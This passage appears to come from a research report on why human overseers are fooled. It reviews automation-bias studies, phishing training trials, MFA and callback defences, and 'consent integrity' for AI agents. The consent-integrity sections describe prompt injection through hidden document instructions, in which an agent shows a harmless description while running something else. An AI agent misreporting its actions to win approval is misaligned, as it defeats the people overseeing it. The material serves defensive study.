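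A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares, on cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI.

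| Who | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% (correct advice) | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | 84.9% (error-free advice) | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| All clinicians in the 2025 comparison | 63% (no advice) | 53% |
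| Physicians among them | 64% (no advice) | 58% |
| Nurse practitioners and similar staff among them | 68% (no advice) | 45% |

The last three rows are the most useful for judging whether an assistant does harm, because they compare wrong advice with no advice. The overall loss of ten percentage points is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The difference between the professions could be due to chance, since the 45% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 70%.

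In the Pakistani trial, some of the gap between the groups arose because the errors replaced good advice, which had presumably raised the other group's score. The gap also averages over cases with and without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. The course did not make physicians immune to the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

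Other experiments found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In a randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI advice misled pathologists in only 0.2% of observations, and AI raised their accuracy overall.

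These low percentages are out of all cases, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so they understate the risk during an attack.

Some of the harm from bad advice has little to do with whether it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered people's accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A human adviser fooled by an adversary is also dangerous, but one AI assistant can advise thousands of overseers at once.

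### Who resisted

Experience helped, at least in medicine. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

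However, overseers who resist an AI's advice may still fail to recognize when it is wrong. In the study of ear images, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents. When the professors rejected its diagnosis, their own final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the system than without it.

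Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. In the latter situation, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer did so in only 8 of 23.

Trusting the citations was reasonable, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of the physicians found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. An adversary who can make a wrong answer look well sourced can exploit that trust. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related finding by Jabbour and colleagues that visual explanations did not stop biased AI recommendations from lowering clinicians' accuracy.

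The split is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign good or bad citations, so physicians who already liked an answer may have judged its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the answer and its sources separately.

These rates can replace the assumption of blind deference in the worked example. If the overseer and the attacked assistant err independently, then out of 100 deceptions, 42 would be caught only by the overseer and 12 only by the assistant. The last column starts from the 30 that the overseer misses when working without the assistant.

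| How the overseer treats the assistant's advice | Catches given up (of 42) | Catches gained (of 12) | Deceptions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it 80% of the time, right or wrong | 34 | 10 | 54 |
| Follows it as the physicians did overall | 15 | 8 | 37 |
| Follows it as they did when a source seemed to support it | 27 | 9 | 48 |

An overseer who can sometimes recognize wrong advice avoids most of the damage, but most of it returns when the advice comes with convincing sources. An overseer who chose as well as the physicians did overall would benefit from the assistant until it missed about 44% of deceptions, whereas one who always deferred to it would start to be harmed at 30%. Doctors answering exam questions may be better or worse at recognizing wrong advice than a bank employee reviewing a payment.

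### Knowledge of AI, and cadets at West Point

Armies want to know whether people who understand AI are harder to mislead with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation. The researchers said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they chose at random whether it was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

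People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence in AI caused by having a little knowledge of it.

The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks. Someone who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake, and most participants had good reason to want help, since they identified an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing. The top end of the curve also represents very few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

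*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice on the easier aircraft was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

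It is unclear why the cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. They knew more about AI, but that knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for group membership. They also got 77% of practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public, but skill at the task did not predict who followed wrong advice either. The explanation may be military training or the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared.

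The same paper concludes that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice, because both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is probably an artifact of how the trials were counted. The researchers meant to count only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But about four ninths of the rounds came with AI advice, so 236 cadets judging five easy aircraft each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 that the paper counts. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

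The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a better-tested system is normally sensible, but a good record may also increase the danger. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the experiments with doctors, planted errors affected 30% to 50% of cases, so the results may understate how readily people follow a rare error from a system they have learned to trust.

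### Patriot and Aegis

An organization's procedures also influence how far its overseers defer. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and fire without human input, and both let a human take over any step.

The Army preferred to let the Patriot missile system run automatically because it was faster. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics later said the Army's training consisted of rote drills that required little judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was waiting for human approval, and an operator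 confirmed the wrong target.

The Navy gives its crews more of the work. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of a possible attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

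The Patriot operators would have done better to overrule their system, but the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe theirs. We can't tell from a few accidents which procedure is safer, especially since no adversary caused them by deception. The choice of procedure would still matter to an adversary, who has to mislead several sailors as well as the system if the crew makes its own identification. Misleading the sailors may be easy, though, if they are under fire and already expect an attack.

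### When attacks become rare

Even an assistant that gives no wrong advice can make its user easier to deceive by removing most attacks before the user sees them. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants processed 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails (60, 15 or 3 attacks). Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, meaning that each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount.

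In what Sawyer and Hancock call a *prevalence paradox*, a person becomes more likely to miss an attack as the automation gets better at removing the others. Layman and Roden found no clear decline in detection in their alarm experiment, but 14% of the alarms were real even in their harder condition.

A higher miss rate can still mean fewer successful attacks if attacks are rarer. Sawyer and Hancock's participants at the 1% attack rate could miss at most three attacks, while anyone at the 20% attack rate who missed more than one attack in 20 let through more than three.

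Signal detection theory predicts that even an ideal overseer would miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose missing an attack is 20 times as bad as reporting a harmless email, and the evidence in attacks averages two standard deviations higher than in harmless emails. Suppose also that the overseer always uses the best threshold for reporting an email. A filter then removes 96% of the attacks and none of the harmless emails.

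| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails | 240 | 240 |
| Attacks that reach the overseer | 60 (20%) | 2.4 (1%) |
| Share of those attacks that the overseer misses | 4% | 42% |
| Successful attacks | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Harmless emails that the overseer reports | 101 | 9 |

The overseer's miss rate rises more than tenfold, but successful attacks fall by half and false reports nearly disappear. Real overseers are not ideal, and a filter tends to leave the attacks that are hardest to recognize. Even so, the number of successful attacks would still fall unless the overseer missed more than 88% of the attacks that got past the filter. Good filtering therefore very probably lowers total harm, although Sawyer and Hancock's experiment had no filter and so could not measure this directly.

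The paradox is more serious when one adversary can get past the filter at will. The filter removes everyone else's attacks, so the overseer no longer expects any. In the example, each of the adversary's messages now has a 42% chance of success instead of 4%. Sawyer and Hancock discuss creating this condition on purpose to attack the human operator instead of the software. This method is the opposite of alert flooding, since the adversary gains by keeping attacks rare. Defenders can make apparent attacks more common again by planting test cases.

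### What happens to skill

An overseer who knows that attacks are possible may still have forgotten how to recognize them. The best-known measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In examinations done without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

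A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of it. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may still have had the skill but lost the habit of searching carefully, which would presumably be easier to restore.

Most other claims about lost skill are inferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a plausible mechanism in which automation bias discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees' ability to generate possible diagnoses and revise them "may be weakened" if they use language models as answer engines. The warnings it cites come mostly from opinion papers and surveys.

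The usual example comes from aviation. On Air France flight 447, inconsistent speed readings caused the autopilot to switch off, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that the accident raised concern that Airbus's protective automation was eroding pilots' skills. But the crew also faced so many cockpit warnings that they had great difficulty recognizing what was happening, which makes the crash weak evidence that their skills had declined. Automation has also made flying much safer, partly by keeping pilots out of difficult situations in which they would have practised their skills.

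Trainees may be a greater concern than experts. The experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions probably learned to read mammograms largely without AI. Newcomers who always have an assistant while learning may not develop the same resistance, even after as many years of practice. Researchers won't be able to test this for some time, because those newcomers are still in training.

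A loss of skill could also go unnoticed for years. Suppose the overseer in the first example came to miss 40% of deceptions alone instead of 30%. With the normal assistant and the same 80% deference, the share missed would rise only from 14% to 16%. An organization that tracks only the combined result could easily overlook that rise. It would discover the full ten-point loss only when it tested the overseer without the assistant or when an adversary disabled the assistant.

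## Verifying identities, evidence and requests

An overseer who cannot tell that a voice is cloned can still hang up and call the real finance director, and this check works even if the overseer suspects nothing. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on logins, defines phishing resistance as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Similar defenses exist for evidence and for AI agents' requests, but they usually prove something narrower than what the overseer wants to know, so an adversary can attack whatever they leave unproved.

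### Calling back

An *out-of-band check* confirms a request through a second channel that the requester does not control. The FBI (2025) advises people who get a call or message to look up the supposed sender's phone number independently and call it before responding. Such a call could have stopped the Hong Kong fraud. A number given in the message is unreliable because it may lead back to the impostor.

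Calling a known number to verify a request proves only that whoever answers confirms it, and that person is sometimes the adversary. The FBI and CISA report that the Scattered Spider group persuades phone companies to transfer employees' numbers to its own SIM cards. Once inside a company, its members often search the staff's chat and email, and they frequently join the calls on which the company discusses the intrusion. An employee who double-checks a request over the company's chat may therefore be asking the intruder. A callback also fails if a real director believes a forged invoice is genuine and confirms the payment.

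Verifying callers is harder for help desks, because they can't use the number on file to reach someone who claims to have lost their phone. The help desk could instead call the employee's manager on a number from the company directory. Personal questions are a much weaker check, since Scattered Spider calls help desks in advance to learn what a reset requires. Recognizing the caller's voice is no better, and NIST forbids voice comparison for logging in.

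The case for callbacks rests mostly on this reasoning and on known frauds, not on a measured effect. The same is true of Confirmation of Payee, a service British banks use to automatically compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. According to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, the service covers over 99% of transactions through Faster Payments and CHAPS, two British payment systems. It should expose an invoice on which a thief has changed the supplier's account number but kept the supplier's name. It doesn't help if the thief has persuaded the customer to pay the account's true owner, because the names match. In the first half of 2024, people in the UK lost over £213 million to fraudsters who tricked them into sending payments.

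### Typing a number instead of tapping "approve"

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. At Uber, this was a phone approval that the contractor could give with a tap. With *number matching*, the user instead has to type a number from the login screen into the phone. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) explains that a user who did not start the login has no number to type, so an attacker gains nothing by sending more requests.

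Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. An intruder with the passwords of 1,000 employees could therefore expect to get into about ten accounts by sending one request to each. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, also reports that attacks based on repeated requests stopped entirely in live customer environments that used number matching and showed users where each login came from. He doesn't say how many customers or attacks this covers, and Microsoft sells the product, but a large effect is plausible given how number matching works.

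NIST no longer accepts a weaker variant in which the user compares two numbers and taps "approve", because a tired user may approve without comparing them. Choosing the number from a short list is not enough either, since the user might guess. Microsoft's 2022 version used two digits, while NIST requires at least six.

An attacker can still get past number matching by telling the user which number to type. Weinert notes that the user shouldn't accept a number from anyone else, but this means the defence depends on the user's judgement again. The attacker who contacted the Uber contractor posed as IT staff and could have supplied a number too.

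### Logins bound to the genuine site

Typed codes and number matching also fail against a convincing copy of the login page. The user enters the password and the code on the copy, and the attacker passes both to the real site before the code expires. NIST therefore doesn't consider any method that relies on typing to be phishing-resistant.

With a *site-bound login*, the user doesn't type a secret into the website. A security key, phone or laptop stores a different secret for each website and selects it by the site's verified domain name. A look-alike site has a different domain name, so the device has no matching secret to use there, even if the user is fooled.

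This happened at Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within one minute, with a link to a copy of the company's login page. According to Cloudflare (2022), three of them entered their passwords. The attacker tried those passwords on the real site but could not log in without the employees' physical security keys. Twilio, which faced a very similar attack at about the same time, was breached. Cloudflare sells security products, and one incident is not a controlled comparison. Still, the case is unusually clear because the attack failed even though it deceived employees.

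CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) ranks site-bound logins and smart cards first. Typed codes from an app and number matching come next, followed by simple approvals. Text messages come last because attackers can intercept them or take over the phone number.

Any of these methods is much better than a password alone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that attackers broke into 0.0079% of Microsoft business accounts that had MFA, compared with 1.0071% of those without it, a reduction of 99.2%. Organizations that turn on MFA may be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the gap. A second result avoids that problem by looking only at accounts with MFA, 7,861 of them, where an attacker had the right password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed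 for about 1% of the accounts that used Microsoft's phone app and 1.66% of those that used text messages. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still puts the protection at over 99%.

These averages are probably too optimistic for an overseer whom an attacker has singled out. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. The study covered several kinds of check, so the figure for site-bound keys alone may be higher.

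The extra step also takes time. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) followed 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, over an academic year. Approving a login on the phone took nearly 8 seconds on average, and 4.35% of logins failed because the user did not complete the step.

A site-bound login proves that a registered device is logging in to the real site. If a help-desk agent registers an impostor's device, as Scattered Spider has persuaded some to do, the impostor's login is valid. Resetting an account therefore needs a check about as strong as the login. The login also can't prevent other kinds of deception. The fake page at Cloudflare was designed to then offer the employee remote-control software, and a finance worker who pays a forged invoice has usually logged in correctly.

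### Signed images, independent sensors and detectors

A digital signature can tie a photograph to the camera that took it. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change, so the file includes a record of its history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for such records.

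A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the scene was what it appeared to be. For example, a signed, unaltered satellite photograph may show a decoy tank. A genuine picture can also mislead if someone attaches the wrong date or place to it, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that an image is fake when more genuine images are signed. Suppose fakes are never signed. If 10% of genuine images are signed, a missing signature multiplies the odds that an image is fake by about 1.1. If 95% are signed, it multiplies the odds by 20. Signatures are therefore most useful in closed systems, such as a hospital where every scanner signs its images. If somebody there added a realistic tumour to a stored CT scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did in their experiment, the altered scan would fail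 the signature check even if the tumour fooled every radiologist.

An independent sensor can expose the decoy tank if it measures something other than appearance, such as heat. A second camera adds little, because the same decoy is likely to fool both cameras. Accountants use the same principle when they compare an invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, which a forger would also have to fake. Even if all the sources agree that the tanks are real, their evidence does not show what the tanks are for.

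Detectors of fabricated media look for traces that image, voice or video generators leave behind. They provide a probability instead of proof, and as with intrusion detectors, a low base rate can make most of their alarms false. Suppose one video call in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of the flagged calls would be fake. That may be enough to justify a quick callback, but not enough to accuse anyone. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance of a fake falls to about 1 in 10,000, but this figure doesn't hold if the adversary has already tested the fake on the same detector.

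NIST requires face-recognition logins to include a test for false faces, such as masks and photographs, and recommends that they accept fewer than 7% of these false faces. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an impostor would have about a 52% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. NIST also limits the number of attempts and accepts a face only together with a physical device.

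The FBI also suggests looking for small flaws in images and videos, such as distorted hands. This advice will become less useful as generators improve and overseers find the flaws harder to see, but a callback works equally well however realistic the fake is.

### Consent integrity

AI agents that work on a person's computer often ask for permission before they run a sensitive command, but the agent usually writes the description that the person approves. An adversary who controls the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a document it reads, can make it describe a harmless settings change while it runs something else. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the missing protection *consent integrity*. It requires that the person see a description that a trusted component has made from the real action, and that only that action can run.

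Weng reports that security researchers demonstrated forged approval requests in 2025, and that the vendors notified considered the problem outside the threats they defend against. In 2026, the security company Wiz discovered a flaw that let malicious code trick six popular coding assistants into editing files outside their permitted area, according to the OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants*.

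The principle "what you see is what you sign" comes from digital signatures. A signature covers the data in a file, but the signer sees only what a program displays, which may differ from that data. The principle requires the two to match. Some banking devices and the hardware wallets that hold cryptocurrency keys meet this requirement with a trusted screen that gets payment details directly from a secure chip, so malware on the computer cannot change what the owner sees.

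Weng points out two reasons why this is harder with an AI agent. The adversary may control the software that describes the action. The action is also often a cryptic command rather than an amount and a recipient, so the trusted component has to work out what the command does without the agent's help.

Consent integrity has four conditions:

1. A trusted component, separate from the agent, writes the description from the real action.
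2. The description includes everything that matters for security, such as sending data elsewhere, reading passwords or deleting files permanently, even if the command is disguised.
3. The agent cannot alter or cover the description, or answer in the person's place.
4. The approval is valid only for the action described, so nothing else can run under it.

No program can fully meet the second condition, because some commands are impossible to analyse in advance. Weng therefore proposes a weaker version, in which the trusted component must alert the person when it cannot inspect an action and must never present such an action as safe.

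### Fewer silent passes, more prompts

Weng built a prototype of the component that analyses commands and tested it on two public collections compiled by others. One lists ways to abuse ordinary programs, and the other gives examples of normal use.

| Prototype's response | 1,330 abusive commands | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the person and names a danger | 30% | 9% |
| Prompts the person and marks the command as impossible to inspect | 60% | 87% |
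| Lets the command pass silently | 10% | 4% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abusive commands, but it also prompted the person on 96% of the ordinary ones. A prompt by itself is therefore no evidence of an attack. A prompt that names a danger is some evidence, since named dangers were more than three times as common among the abusive commands. The message that a command cannot be inspected was more common among the ordinary commands, so it is of almost no use to the person.

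The two collections are not quite comparable, because the abusive commands use 478 programs and the ordinary ones use 6,503, many of which a typical developer would never use. Someone who mostly uses a few familiar programs would see fewer prompts than reported here.

The prototype lets programs on a trusted list run without a prompt if it detects nothing dangerous in the command. Every abusive command that passed without a prompt used a program on this list. Removing a program from the list would make the prototype prompt the person about its abuses, but also about every ordinary use. Adding programs has the opposite effect. Nearly all the ordinary commands that the prototype could not inspect used programs not on the list.

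Weng concludes that a program that only examines commands before they run can be tuned along this trade-off but cannot eliminate it. Better analysis still helps, as silent passes fell from 15% to 10% after Weng extended the prototype to recognize more kinds of danger.

The prototype also explained or flagged all 22 disguised attacks Weng wrote for it and blocked all three attempts to substitute another action after approval. Weng gives these results little weight because an earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test cases while missing common abuses.

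The prototype does not include the trusted display or the software that would intercept every action the agent takes. Weng assumes that both exist and work. If the agent could bypass the trusted component or draw over the approval window, an accurate description would not protect anyone. Weng also didn't test the prototype with a commercial agent. The 90% therefore measures only how well one component of the defense analyses commands.

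### Whether people understand a true description

Consent integrity guarantees an accurate description, but the person may still not see what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request is truthful and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a display could meet the four conditions without revealing a problem that began several steps earlier.

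Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
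| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, while approvals of harmless ones fell by only six, so people did not simply become more suspicious. Organizing the facts around the consequence had a less certain benefit. It lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two displays.

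In an experiment where half of all requests were unsafe, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the best display. Overseers who rarely see unsafe requests may well do worse, as Sawyer and Hancock's participants did when malicious emails were rare.

The software that traced the earlier steps did better when it blocked actions without asking anyone. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two small language models, it cut runs with a forbidden result from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With each model, it prevented only four of the harmless tasks from being completed.

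This software avoided much of the trade-off that Weng describes because its task was easier. It had the user's prohibitions and a complete record of a limited set of tools for email, documents and purchasing, whereas Weng's prototype had to judge arbitrary commands without the user's instructions. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, one model finished 77% of its harmless tasks, down from 83%.

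Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and ask people only when it lacks the evidence to decide. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes fixed rules for certain actions. For the most sensitive decisions, it proposes that the person prove their identity instead of answering yes or no. Pressing a button on a security key would do this and make it harder for an agent to approve its own request. The paper treats the threshold for asking a person at all as an open question.

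## Managing workload, training and judgement

People who have to approve hundreds of requests a day will examine few of them properly, even if every request is accurate. An organization can send them fewer requests, train them better or change how they reach a decision. Researchers have tested training on tens of thousands of employees, with mostly disappointing results, but have tested the other two measures much less.

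### Which decisions reach a person

OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and keeping people for high-impact ones. It also advises ranking the review queue by risk, limiting notifications and spreading the work among reviewers. Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense claims a month, 300 of them for large sums, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking every claim would take 833 hours, while checking only the large ones would take 25, so reviewers could spend longer on each.

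One objection to automating small decisions is that attackers can target whatever nobody checks. If software approves every claim under $1,000, a thief who wants $50,000 can submit 56 claims for $900. OWASP's example of an automated expense system describes a slower method, in which an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims until the software, which flagged them at first, learns to treat them as normal. In another OWASP example, the attacker makes the system send reviewers thousands of low-priority requests, and they end up approving high-value fraud without reading it. Automating the small claims would keep those requests from reaching reviewers, but it would also leave fewer people to notice if the software was learning to accept fraud.

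Limiting notifications has a similar weakness, because an attacker can use up the limit with trivial requests and keep an important one off the screen. RADAMS instead makes alerts less prominent, which at least lets the overseer open them. OWASP reports no tests of how well its recommendations work.

An organization can make automatic approval less attractive to attackers by reserving some of its reviewers' time for random inspection:

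> chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − share inspected × chance of recognizing fraud)ⁿ

where n is the number of fraudulent claims. If reviewers inspect 2% of the small claims and recognize 70% of the fraud they see, they have about a 55% chance of catching at least one of the thief's 56 claims. That takes about 16 hours a month. Their chance of catching a single fraudulent claim is only 1.4%, so random inspection is no substitute for checking the large ones.

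Random inspection also lets the organization estimate how much fraud the software lets through, provided that nobody can predict which cases the reviewers will pick. The estimate is rough. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 194 claims, about 1.5% of all small claims, or 150 a month, could still be fraudulent.

In a security operations center, grouping similar alerts probably saves the most time, but an analyst who checks a small random sample from a group of fake alerts will usually miss a real one among them. Opening the alerts that differ most from the rest would probably work better, unless the attacker has made the real one look typical.

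Analysts who get no help with their workload find their own ways to reduce it. Ndichu and colleagues mention rules that hide a whole kind of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign, all of which leave gaps that a skilled attacker can use. The survey also defines measures that would reveal the problem where a count of closed alerts would not, such as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

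### Why phishing training has small effects

Many organizations send their employees simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This practice, called *embedded training*, is based on the idea that people learn best immediately after a mistake.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health. The organization sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, just an error page. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% on one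 about vacation policy.

An average of about 13.8% of the control group clicked on each of the ten emails in the trial. An intruder who emails ten such employees and needs one click has about a 77% chance of success. Training would lower that to 72%.

The effect is small partly because few people see the lesson. In a typical month, about 10% of employees clicked and the other 90% were not shown it, although 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the study. Those who saw the lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

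People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than people who received one and didn't finish it, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt this, because people who finished a static page of advice showed no such benefit. However, the interactive lessons required an answer to every question and had lower completion rates, so finishing one may have selected more strongly for careful people.

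*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Nearly all had to complete a video course with a quiz, and about half also did interactive exercises. Within three months, each employee received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on how many people clicked (p = 0.450) or reported the email (p = 0.417). But the company could leave only 462 people untrained, so the control group's click rate could be off by nearly three percentage points in either direction. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed one as small as that found in San Diego.

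An earlier trial found that training did harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study from ETH Zurich, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 for the other half. The page may have reassured people too much. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered it said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

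*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), the ETH group's follow-up study of 4,554 employees, did find an improvement after training. But a message that only warned of consequences worked at least as well as a lesson, so the benefit seems to come from the reminder. Forcing the most susceptible employees to take the training did not significantly help them, and neither did rewards for reporting phishing.

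Most organizations couldn't detect effects like these in their own records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that people are given training because they clicked, so comparing trained and untrained staff mixes up the effect of training with how vulnerable people were beforehand. A drop in clicks can also look like progress when that month's email was just easier to spot.

Two other measures in the 2021 trial did much better than training. Employees who saw a short warning above the simulated emails took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 for those who saw no warning. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better than the short one. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a real filter misses some phishing and also puts warnings on harmless emails, which teaches people to ignore them.

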